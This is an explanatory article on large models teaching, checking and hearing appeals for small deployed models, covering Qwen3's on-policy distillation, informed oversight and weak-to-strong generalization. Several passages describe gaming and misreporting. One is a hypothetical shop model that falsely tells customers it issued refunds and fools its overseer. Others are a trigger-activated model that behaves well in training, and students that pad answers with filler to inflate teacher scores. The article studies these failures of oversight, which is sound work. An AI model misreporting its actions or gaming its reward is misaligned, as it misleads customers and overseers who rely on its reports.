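# Large AI models as teachers, checkers and appeal authorities for smaller deployed models

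## The three roles of a large model and why small models are deployed

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it, which lets it answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Developers usually offer their models in several sizes. The largest do best on hard problems but cost the most to run, so companies give much of their routine work to smaller ones. A large model can still supervise a small one by training it, checking what it writes, or ruling on cases that the small model cannot settle. "Large" and "small" are relative, so the supervisor in one system may be the small model in another.

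### What makes a model large

A model reads and writes text as tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "Your refund will arrive within five", it might give "days" 70%, "business" 25% and everything else the remaining 5%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities matter for supervision because a large model can pass the whole list to a small one, and the list carries more information than the single token picked from it.

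The model's parameters are the numbers that turn input into probabilities, and training sets them. Developers first train the model on general text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that the model becomes more likely to write text like them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

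Strictly, a model's size is its number of parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters, which take up 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. Engineers can compress each parameter to half a byte with some loss of quality, and the model then fits easily on a phone. A model with several hundred billion parameters needs a rack of specialised chips in a data centre. It is usually slower too, because the computer has to work through all the parameters (or, in many recent designs, a selected part of them) for every token it produces.

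The extra parameters do improve accuracy. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 40.0% at the first attempt, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.7%.

### Why companies deploy the small one

Small models are deployed mostly because they cost less to run. Anthropic publishes prices for its models rather than parameter counts, and the prices vary widely. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* and *Claude Fable 5.2* and on its general price list. The last column assumes a customer-service reply for which the model reads 2,000 tokens (the shop's rules, the order, the customer's message) and writes 300.

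| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of a million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $350 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $7,000 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $14,000 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $28,000 |

Fable costs 80 times as much as Haiku. The ratio is smaller for prompts above 100,000 tokens, where Haiku's price rises fivefold, but prompts below that limit made up about 90% of requests to earlier Haiku models, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*. Real bills would be higher than the table's, because customers pay for the extra tokens a model writes when it reasons before answering.

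Small models are also deployed because they can answer quickly. Someone on a voice call will not wait a minute for an answer, and Anthropic markets Haiku for chat, voice agents and live support for that reason. But a small model is only fast if its operator keeps its reasoning short. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked the model for the same drawing at different effort settings. The lowest setting took 7 seconds and cost under a tenth of a cent, while the highest took 5 minutes 9 seconds and cost 3.4 cents. A model small enough to run on a phone also works without a connection, and the user's data can stay on the device.

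How much performance a company gives up by choosing a cheaper model depends heavily on the task. In Anthropic's own comparison of Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5, which costs half as much, the two score similarly on a test of operating a computer (89.3% against 87.2%). On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, Fable scores 41.3% and Opus 21.3%. Password resets and delivery queries are presumably more like the computer tasks than the freelance projects. The gap also changes over time. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reported that the new small model coded about as well as Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost. *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that Haiku 5.5 comes near Sonnet 5.5 on benchmarks, at a twentieth of the price for short prompts.

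So a company that gets a million customer messages a month has good reason to let a small model answer nearly all of them. The case for leaving that model unsupervised is weaker, because even if 99% of its replies are fine, it still sends about 10,000 bad ones a month.

### Three roles in one shop

Suppose an online furniture shop puts a small model in its chat window. A large model's first possible role is to teach the small one, its student. It might write several thousand example conversations, which the shop uses to fine-tune the student. It might also score the student's own replies, either as a whole or token by token, as in the method called on-policy distillation. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or probabilities is generally called distillation.

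As a verifier, the large model reads the small model's draft before the customer does. Suppose the draft promises a refund within two days, but the shop's policy is ten. The verifier can either reject the draft or correct and approve it.

Now suppose a customer asks for a refund on a sofa cover 34 days after delivery, and the rules allow 30. The courier left the cover with a neighbour, who then went on holiday for two weeks, and the rules don't cover delivery to a neighbour. The small model refuses, the customer objects, and the system passes the case up to the large model, which is called escalation. The large model reads the file and grants the refund. It is acting as the appeal authority, so its decision replaces the small model's.

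In both of the last two roles a large model overrules a small one, but the roles differ in whether the large model has a standard to apply. A verifier compares a draft with an existing standard, and the shop can count how often it gets the comparison right. An appeal authority has to work out what the standard should be for a case that nobody foresaw. The shop can ask whether the manager would have agreed about the neighbour, but it has no established correct answer to check the decision against.

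Teaching happens before deployment, while checking and hearing appeals happen as customers write in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between what a model learns in training and what it picks up at inference time, when someone queries it. For supervision, this timing affects both what the shop pays and how mistakes spread. The shop pays for teaching once, and the result sits in the student's parameters and shapes every later reply, including replies to messages the teacher never saw. If the teacher is wrong about the refund period, the error carries into every reply that mentions it. A verifier's mistake spoils one reply at a time, but the shop pays for every check, and the small model doesn't improve unless someone trains it on the corrections.

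Having a large model check every reply removes most of the saving from using a small one. If Fable reads every Haiku draft with its context and returns a 20-token verdict, a million replies cost about $19,500, compared with $28,000 if Fable writes them all. If Fable instead takes over only the hardest 2% of cases, the total is about $910. Caching makes checking cheaper, because the shop's rules are the same in every prompt and Anthropic charges $0.20 instead of $8 per million tokens for stored text that Fable reads again. But the results still depend heavily on how the system picks the cases the large model sees. If it picks the 2% by the small model's own uncertainty, it will miss cases where the small model is confident but wrong.

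### Why a stronger overseer should work, and when it does not

The theoretical case for putting the stronger system in charge owes much to Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback. An overseer that is smarter than the system it trains should notice bad behaviour and can penalise it, but Christiano argues that it can still fail when the system knows something relevant that the overseer does not. The Alignment Newsletter, in its account of his work on what he calls informed oversight, gives the example of a model whose task is to write original literature. The model copies from a book, and the overseer rewards the plagiarism because, although it is the better critic, it cannot search every book ever written.

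Christiano therefore asks for an overseer that knows everything the student knows. His term for this is universality: an overseer is universal with respect to a class of programs if we would trust its beliefs whatever beliefs we heard from any program in that class. Given such an overseer, the argument takes a few lines. Let $U(a)$ be the true value of an action $a$, and let the overseer give the reward

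$$r(a) = E[U(a)],$$

where the expectation uses the overseer's beliefs. Suppose the student has learned to choose whichever action earns more reward, and it chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$. Then $r(a_1) > r(a_2)$, so the overseer expects $a_1$ to turn out better. We trust the overseer's beliefs over the student's and over our own. So we should expect $a_1$ to turn out better too, and the student has made the right choice by our lights.

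The arrangement depends almost entirely on that trust. Arbital's *Informed oversight* says the reward must be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the student, which means roughly that the student cannot predict where the overseer's scores will be off. It adds that this is hard to achieve even when the overseer is smarter than the student.

Suppose the furniture shop's small model learns to write "I have issued your refund" without calling the payment system. Customers in the training conversations sound pleased, and a large model that reads only the conversation gives a high score, as would an even larger one. The payment log would fix the problem, and a medium-sized model with the log would do better than the largest model without it. Christiano's practical version of universality allows this kind of help, because the overseer only has to know more than the particular system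 it is training, and it may use that system's internal computation as a hint. Handing over a log is easy, but how to read a neural network's computation well enough is an open research problem.

The argument also depends on the student continuing to choose the high-reward action after training ends, on inputs unlike those it trained on. The Alignment Newsletter gives a deliberately silly counterexample, a model that behaves well until it learns that someone has factored a certain enormous number. An overseer could know everything this model knows during training and still see nothing wrong. Christiano proposes having an adversary search in advance for situations in which the model would misbehave. Supervision at run time is a cruder safeguard, but the supervisor sees the unusual case when it arrives.

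### Weak supervisors and strong models

Much of the research on supervising AI studies the opposite arrangement, in which the supervisor is less capable than the model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a project at OpenAI, used small models supervising large ones as a stand-in for people supervising models much more capable than themselves. The researchers worried that people will one day have to do this, and a person cannot reliably tell whether, for example, a million lines of complicated code are safe to run.

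They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label fresh examples, mistakes included, and then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

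If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the large model reaches 75% after training on the small model's labels, the PGR is 0.5. The PGR was about that high on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 (from 2019) supervised GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor because it already had much of the relevant knowledge, and training on the faulty labels was enough to bring it out. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the PGR to nearly 0.8. Results were poor on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real supervision, and no method worked consistently in every setting.

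Later work has added detail but has not removed the difficulty. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the strong model's errors and traces them largely to the supervisor, which has to be accurate on new cases and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The paper also warns against training the strong model for too long, because it then starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Jin and colleagues ask less of the weak model, which only criticises an answer for the strong model to revise. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as critic, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 71.7% to 75.0% on 60 AIME problems. That is a gain of two problems, and some of it may come from having a second attempt. With a different pair of models, the gain on a test of following instructions was more convincing,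 from 61.6% to 72.1%.

Using a large model to supervise a small one is the easier side of this problem. The harder side remains, because somebody has to supervise the large model. In the furniture shop that is a manager, who may know less than Fable about consumer law and has no time to read its reasoning. If the large model is already the most capable one available, there is no stronger model to check it. The arrangement reduces the manager's work, since the manager can read a sample of the large model's decisions instead of a million chats. But those decisions now matter more, and if the two models came from the same base or the same training data, the large one may miss the same errors the small one makes.

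### What each system has to settle

Whoever builds such a system has to decide what can trigger a call to the large model, such as the small model itself, a fixed rule, a separate program that sorts requests, or a customer complaint. They also have to decide which answer to use when the models disagree, and whether a person can overturn that choice. Finally, they need to know how the supervision helps and harms the small model. It may become slower, lose abilities it had before the training, or pick up habits from its teacher that nobody meant to pass on.

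## Qwen3: a large model grades every token a small one writes

Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba released in 2025, ranges from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the flagship models went through several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while six smaller models learned mainly from a larger Qwen3 model. The biggest of the six has 30 billion parameters, and the larger model had either 32 billion or 235 billion.

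Training had two phases. In the first, the small model learned to imitate text that the large one had written. In the second, the small model wrote the text and the large one graded every token. After release, the small model does not use the large one.

### Copying the teacher's text

In reinforcement learning, a language model's policy is its way of choosing the next token. Distillation is off-policy when the student trains on text generated by a different policy, in this case the teacher's. Alibaba had its teacher models answer a set of prompts, sometimes with written-out reasoning and sometimes without, and fine-tuned the students on those answers.

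The method requires only text from the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by its large model R1.

The weakness of learning from the teacher's text shows when the student makes a mistake. Suppose the teacher solves a competition problem in forty lines of algebra without an error. The student learns what line 12 should look like when lines 1 to 11 are right. If it drops a minus sign in line 5 while working alone, it has to continue from text unlike anything it trained on. The teacher's text never shows how to notice such an error or recover from it.

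*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the worst case, taken from older research on imitation. If the student makes mistakes at a rate $\epsilon$ per step while still on the teacher's path, the number of spoiled steps over $T$ steps can grow as $\epsilon T^2$, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. With one mistake per thousand steps and an answer of 100 steps, that is on the order of 10 spoiled steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens per answer, so the squared term matters a lot.

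Another problem is that a student can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The furniture shop might not notice this for a while, since the replies would sound right even when the refund dates were wrong.

### Grading the student's text

On-policy distillation has the student write instead. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab describes, one round goes like this:

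1. The student answers a prompt, and the software records the probability that the student gave to each token it picked.
2. The teacher reads the same prompt and the same answer. It writes nothing, but the software records the probability that the teacher gives to each of the student's tokens at the point where it appears.
3. For each token, the software subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's.
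4. It flips the sign. The result serves as the token's advantage, which is the number reinforcement learning uses to decide whether to make a choice more likely (positive) or less likely (negative), and how strongly.
5. Training adjusts the student's parameters, and the changed student writes new answers for the next round.

Let $s_t$ be the probability that the student gave to the token it picked at position $t$, and $q_t$ the probability that the teacher gives to the same token, each based on the prompt and the answer so far. Then

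$$d_t = \log s_t - \log q_t, \qquad A_t = -d_t.$$

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop when a refund will arrive. Both models have the shop's rules in their prompt, which give the refund time as ten days. The student writes "within two days", and the probabilities are as follows (with natural logarithms).

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | $d_t$ | Advantage $A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
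| within | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| two | 0.60 | 0.02 | +3.40 | −3.40 |
| days | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Nearly all the correction falls on "two". The word "days" even gets a slightly positive score, although the phrase it completes is false, because the teacher scores each token given everything before it, and "days" is the obvious next word after "within two". Thinking Machines Lab saw the same pattern in a real answer to a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer was zero, because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the puzzle as plain arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fell on the words that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but the wrong final answer drew no penalty because it followed from the reasoning before it.

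A single $d_t$ is a noisy estimate of a more stable quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' whole lists of probabilities. Say that at the second position the student gives "two" 60%, "ten" 30% and "five" 10%, while the teacher gives them 2%, 95% and 3%. The reverse KL weights each log difference by how often the student would pick that word:

$$0.60 \ln\tfrac{0.60}{0.02} + 0.30 \ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.95} + 0.10 \ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.03} \approx 1.82.$$

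The KL divergence is zero only when the two lists of probabilities match. Forward KL uses the teacher's probabilities as weights, and training on the teacher's text amounts to minimising it. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when the student is too small to match the teacher completely. Suppose the teacher solves half the problems of some kind by algebra and half by geometry. Forward KL pushes the student to use both methods, even if it then does neither well. Reverse KL lets the student settle on one, because it penalises the student for writing things the teacher rarely would.

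Alibaba's procedure compares the models' scores for the possible next tokens, whereas Thinking Machines Lab looked only at the token the student picked. The single-token method takes less computation, but as Song and Zheng point out, a penalty on "two" does not indicate which word would be better. The update mostly raises the probability of words the student already rated as likely, so "ten", at 30%, would benefit. If the student had given "ten" a probability of one in a million, the penalty on "two" would hardly help it. In practice this limitation may matter little. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that the single-token method did about as well as versions that used up to 64 of the likeliest tokens at each position.

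### One mark per token or one per answer

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a checker would mark the whole refund reply wrong, and training would make "within", "two" and "days" all less likely. The student would need many replies, including some that happened to contain "ten", to learn that "two" was the error. A mathematical solution of 10,000 tokens also gets only one mark. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that reinforcement learning supplies a fixed amount of information per answer, regardless of length, while distillation supplies an amount that grows with the number of tokens.

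The company compares the three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's moves.

Grading also takes a large model much less compute than writing. The model has to run 10,000 times in sequence to write 10,000 tokens, but only once to grade them. The teacher can also grade an answer before it is finished. The method needs no answer key, which would suit the furniture shop, where most replies aren't right or wrong in the way a sum is. The drawback is that the student is trained to match whatever the teacher would do, including the teacher's mistakes and possibly traits that nobody meant to teach.

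### What Qwen3 gained

*Qwen3 Technical Report* compares the two methods on the 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs started from the same version of the model, already trained by off-policy distillation, and used only math and coding problems. A GPU hour is one hour of use of one of the chips that train these models.

| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
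|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not given |
| then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

The student solved about 16 or 17 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME before this training, about 20 after reinforcement learning, and about 22 after learning from a teacher instead, which took a tenth of the compute. Alibaba averaged these results over 64 attempts at each problem. These are 2025 models, and their scores matter here only for comparing the two methods.

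The comparison is fairly convincing. Reinforcement learning ought to do best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and it still lost on every benchmark. But the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, which had itself been through reinforcement learning. Alibaba wanted the large model anyway, while a company without one would have to train it first or use someone else's.

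Thinking Machines Lab's explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning spends most of its computing on searching for strategies that work, and once one model has found a strategy, another can copy it without repeating the search. The company tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning, then using the result to teach the original base model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The student's training also used shorter answers and smaller batches, and the company estimated that it took 50 to 100 times less computing overall.

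The company's replication of the Qwen3 result began with the same base model. Fine-tuning on 400,000 answers written by a larger model brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text instead would have taken about 2 million prompts in total. On-policy distillation used roughly 9 times less computing than that if the text already exists, and 30 times less if the teacher still has to write it. Both figures are extrapolated from a trend line, because nobody ran the 2-million-prompt alternative.

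The article presents the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the teacher and bases its cost estimates on it. According to a footnote, however, the replication used the finished 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the teacher because it worked slightly better. The replication is therefore evidence that a student can learn from a better-trained model of its own size.

A teacher of the same size can also restore abilities that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned the finished 8-billion-parameter model on a mix of internal company documents and chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. The company then used the original model as a teacher on ordinary chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose again, to 41%. A shop that fine-tunes a small model on its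 own rulebook could see a similar drop and try the same method to reverse it.

### The technique in 2026

Several developers adopted on-policy distillation in 2026, mostly to combine models of similar size. They use reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then use them all to teach a single student. Each specialist grades only the answers in its own field. In a blog post on that year's model reports, Yumo Xu finds the approach in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 and DeepSeek-V4, and notes that teacher and student usually descend from the same model. Xiaomi's *MOPD* (2026) explains that the alternatives, training one model on everything at once or fine-tuning it on the specialists' text, are either inefficient or lose some of the specialists' abilities.

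Later reports use the same method with different details. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers of 250 billion parameters each. They don't all fit in the chips' memory at once, so the software loads them one at a time, and the student learns from each teacher's full list of token probabilities. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists, and the student learns only from the probability a teacher gives to the token the student picked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) has two teachers, one for long tasks with tools and one for alignment. *IronLLM* (2026) applies the method to a model of 0.6 billion parameters for robots and other devices, and there too the specialists start from the same small model as the student.

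None of this is evidence that a large model makes a good teacher for a small one. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) rightly distinguishes between learning from a specialist and learning from a larger general model from outside. A specialist is better than the student in its own field but may be worse elsewhere, while the larger model is often better at everything. Qwen3's small models are an example of the second case, which is not always easier, although it seems as if it should be.

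### When a stronger teacher teaches worse

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried four teachers for one student, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Two were the finished Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the other two were versions of these with further reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter model with the extra training was the best of the four at mathematics, averaging 65.4% over seven benchmarks, while its 1.7-billion-parameter counterpart averaged 50.2%. But the student did better with the smaller of these two teachers, reaching 28.1% against 26.7% with the larger.

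The larger teacher's results may be less bad than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training, but the results table gives that pairing 9.4%, or 13.5% with an adjustment to the scores. According to the table, both teachers beat reinforcement learning without a teacher, which got the student to 22.4% on average. It is still surprising that the larger teacher's extra ability did not help the student.

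To explain it, Wang and colleagues propose a measure they call informativeness. Let $\bar{A}$ be the advantage averaged over all the tokens of an answer. Then

$$\mathcal{I} = E[\bar{A} \mid \text{answer correct}] - E[\bar{A} \mid \text{answer wrong}],$$

where both averages run over answers that the student wrote. If the teacher's scores average −0.2 on correct answers and −0.5 on wrong ones, $\mathcal{I}$ is +0.3, and training tends to favour correct answers. If the two figures are the other way round, $\mathcal{I}$ is −0.3, and the teacher penalises the student more for being right. That sounds perverse, but a strong model might well give low probability to a correct solution that is clumsier than anything it would write.

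In these runs, the larger reinforcement-trained teacher had negative informativeness throughout. The smaller one's informativeness started below zero and later became positive, and the student's scores then rose sharply. Informativeness stayed near zero for the two ordinary teachers. Their student improved quickly at first and then stalled on the harder problems.

When the researchers replaced the base model with the finished 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, the student did better with the larger teacher. Nearly all of that lead, which the researchers call decisive, comes from AIME 2025, where the student scored 37.5% with the larger teacher and 32.5% with the smaller. On the three other tests, the scores with the two teachers were within two points of each other, and the student did better with the smaller teacher on one. The safer reading is that a student loses less from having a strong teacher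 when it already works more like that teacher.

Li and colleagues study the mismatch through what they call thinking patterns, which they measure by overlap. Overlap is the share of tokens that appear on both models' lists of the most likely next words. In one pair of runs, the student was DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on text from R1. One teacher was a version of that model after reinforcement learning. With this teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them, and the overlap rose from about 72% to 91%. The other teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which was slightly stronger at mathematics. With this teacher, the student did not improve, and the overlap stayed flat.

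Their explanation is that a teacher must reason in a way the student can follow and must also offer something the student's training did not already cover. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model had learned from the same R1 text as the student, so its higher score did not necessarily mean it had anything new to teach. In a further experiment, the researchers used the reinforcement-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement training. When they used the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher instead, the student fell to the same level, even though this teacher had scored a little higher than the student.

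The two papers' results both fit the idea that teacher and student should reason alike, although they seem to conflict. One of the teachers that worked well for Li and colleagues was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning, and the student was again the 1.7-billion-parameter base model. That teacher also began as a base model, while the one that failed for Wang and colleagues began as a finished assistant.

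The evidence on informativeness is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues checked whether the failing 7-billion-parameter teacher could tell good answers from bad. Given one correct and one wrong answer by the student, it scored the correct one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. A teacher can therefore pass this kind of test and still fail to teach, so checking informativeness probably identifies only some bad teachers. The researchers suspect that the failing teacher's scores for individual tokens pull the student in different directions and largely cancel out, but they have not tested this directly.

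One remedy is to start with the off-policy method. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before the grading began, it performed much better than a student that started with on-policy distillation. Alibaba trained its small models in the same order. The teacher's text may be a poor guide to the student's mistakes, but it brings the student close enough to the teacher for the grading to be useful.

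### Long answers and inflated scores

A teacher also becomes less reliable as the student's answer gets longer. On-policy distillation can put the teacher in situations it never trained on, as off-policy distillation does to the student, because the teacher has to judge the 12,000th token of an argument it would never have made. Li and colleagues cut off long student answers at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, it eventually became unstable, starting at the ends of the answers, which makes it harder to teach a small model long tasks.

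A developer also can't rely on the teacher's scores alone to tell whether training is working. Wang and colleagues found students whose scores rose while their accuracy fell, although Thinking Machines Lab called reverse KL "unhackable" on the grounds that a low value always means the student is doing what the teacher would probably do. Some students raised their average score per token by adding filler. Suppose a wrong solution scores −300 in total over 1,000 tokens, an average of −0.3 per token. Adding 9,000 tokens of filler with scores near zero shrinks the average to −0.03. Other students stopped after an opening such as "We are given the problem", which the teacher scored well, and never got to the mathematics.

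They reduce extreme scores in one of two ways. The first is to cap them. The second is to replace each advantage $A$ with $\mathrm{sign}(A)\log(1+|A|)$, which would turn the −3.40 for "two" into −1.48 and leave the scores for "within" and "days" almost unchanged. With the logarithm, the smaller teacher's student went from 28.1% to 30.4%. With the larger teacher, the logarithm made almost no difference and the cap worked better. They think a distant teacher's extreme scores contain more noise, which the cap removes and the logarithm keeps.

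### Weighting the teacher's advice

Another response is to check whether each piece of the teacher's advice would help this student. Suppose a problem can be solved by a shortcut or by a longer, safer method. The student chooses the shortcut 60% of the time. It succeeds in only 30% of its attempts with the shortcut and 80% with the safer method, so its overall success rate is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 50\%$. The teacher rarely fails with the shortcut and chooses it 80% of the time. If the student copies that preference without getting any better at the shortcut, its success rate drops to $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 40\%$.

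Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, propose to weight each of the teacher's choices by its benefit to the student:

$$A^S(h,a) = Q^S(h,a) - V^S(h).$$

Here $Q^S(h,a)$ is the student's chance of success if it writes token $a$ after the text $h$ and then finishes the answer itself, and $V^S(h)$ is its chance if it carries on as usual. In the example the shortcut gets $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ and the safer method gets $+0.3$, so training moves the student away from the shortcut even though the teacher favours it. Trying out every alternative would take far too much computation, so the researchers estimate the weights from the answers the student has already written, the final mark on each, and the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

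They also tested how often the teacher's advice is bad. In each of 512 answers by a 1.7-billion-parameter student, they replaced the token a 4-billion-parameter teacher disagreed with most with the teacher's preferred token, then let the student finish. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Swapping one token is a crude test, since a student trained with this teacher would also be better at continuing from the teacher's token. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that the teacher's choice is always worth copying.

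Weighting brings modest gains when the teacher is a larger model. On AIME 2024 the student scored 35.0%, against 32.1% and 32.6% for two plain versions of on-policy distillation, a lead of less than one problem out of 30. The lead was clearer on problems held out from the training collection, at 78.4% against 73.2%. Plain distillation stayed slightly ahead on another mathematics contest and on a test covering several programming languages. Weighting also brings back the need for a final mark on every answer, which is easy to supply in mathematics but much harder for a reply about a sofa cover.

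Sabbaghi and colleagues then removed the larger teacher. They gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model the worked solutions and used it to grade the same model working without them. With the new weighting, the student again reached 35.0% on AIME 2024, but did worse on the held-out problems than with the larger teacher. The worked solutions helped the small grader much as the payment log would help the furniture shop's overseer.

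Sakana AI found something similar with off-policy teaching. It gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher both the questions and the answers, and rewarded it for explanations that helped a student reach the solution. Students of the same size trained on these explanations averaged 26.3% on a set of mathematics and science tests, compared with 18.9% for those trained on text from DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter student also scored higher with the small teacher than with R1, 37.6% to 34.4%, although the small teacher could not have solved many of the problems without the answers.

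## Small Qwen3 students: what distillation fails to pass on

A rising test score doesn't show what a student has learned from its teacher. In *Solving Without Stopping* (September 2026), researchers in Luxembourg and France studied three small students during on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores every token the student writes. All three got better at solving mathematics problems, but the two smallest almost lost the ability to stop and give an answer when they reasoned at length.

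The teacher was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the students were Qwen3 models with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers ran them in a non-thinking mode, in which a model answers directly, and a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length, writes a marker that ends the reasoning, and then answers. The non-thinking students started as base models. The thinking students first had to learn the format, so the researchers fine-tuned them on 5,878 short solutions from a public collection or, in separate runs, on 1,524 of the teacher's own solutions. Distillation then used 13,597 problems, with no reward for correct answers and a limit of 7,168 tokens per response in the main runs.

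The tests were the 30 problems of AIME 2026, 40 from an easier American competition called the AMC, and 200 school word problems from a collection called GSM8K. Each student tried every competition problem 48 times and every word problem 32 times. If a student gets $c_i$ of its $n$ attempts right on problem $i$, and there are $N$ problems, then

$$p@1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_i}{n}, \qquad p@n = \frac{\text{number of problems with } c_i \geq 1}{N}.$$

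p@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and p@n is the share of problems the student solved at least once. A problem solved in 12 of 48 attempts counts as 0.25 towards p@1 and 1 towards p@n.

### Two ceilings

The table gives averages over the three tests. The thinking students in it are the ones that started from the short public solutions.

| Student | p@1 before | p@n before | p@1 after | p@1 after, as a share of the teacher's |
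|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, non-thinking | 42.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 92% |
| 1.7B, non-thinking | 29.4% | 64.6% | 44.0% | 74% |
| 0.6B, non-thinking | 4.8% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 55% |
| 4B, thinking | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 76% |
| 1.7B, thinking | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 46% |
| 0.6B, thinking | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 34% |

The first limit on a student is what it could already do before training. Across 27 combinations of student, training route and test, a trained student never did better in one attempt than it had done in 48 attempts before training. This is weak evidence on its own, because 48 attempts is a generous allowance. Stronger evidence is that problems a student had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of its improvement. In thinking mode, one attempt by the trained 4B student did about as well as four attempts by the untrained one. For the two smaller students,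 one attempt after training did about as well as two before.

Distillation can still increase the number of problems a student is able to solve. On AIME 2026, the 4B student in thinking mode went from solving 12 of the 30 problems at least once to solving 21. *Qwen3 Technical Report* also found that on-policy distillation raised the share of mathematics problems a student solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. This improvement seems most limited in the smallest students.

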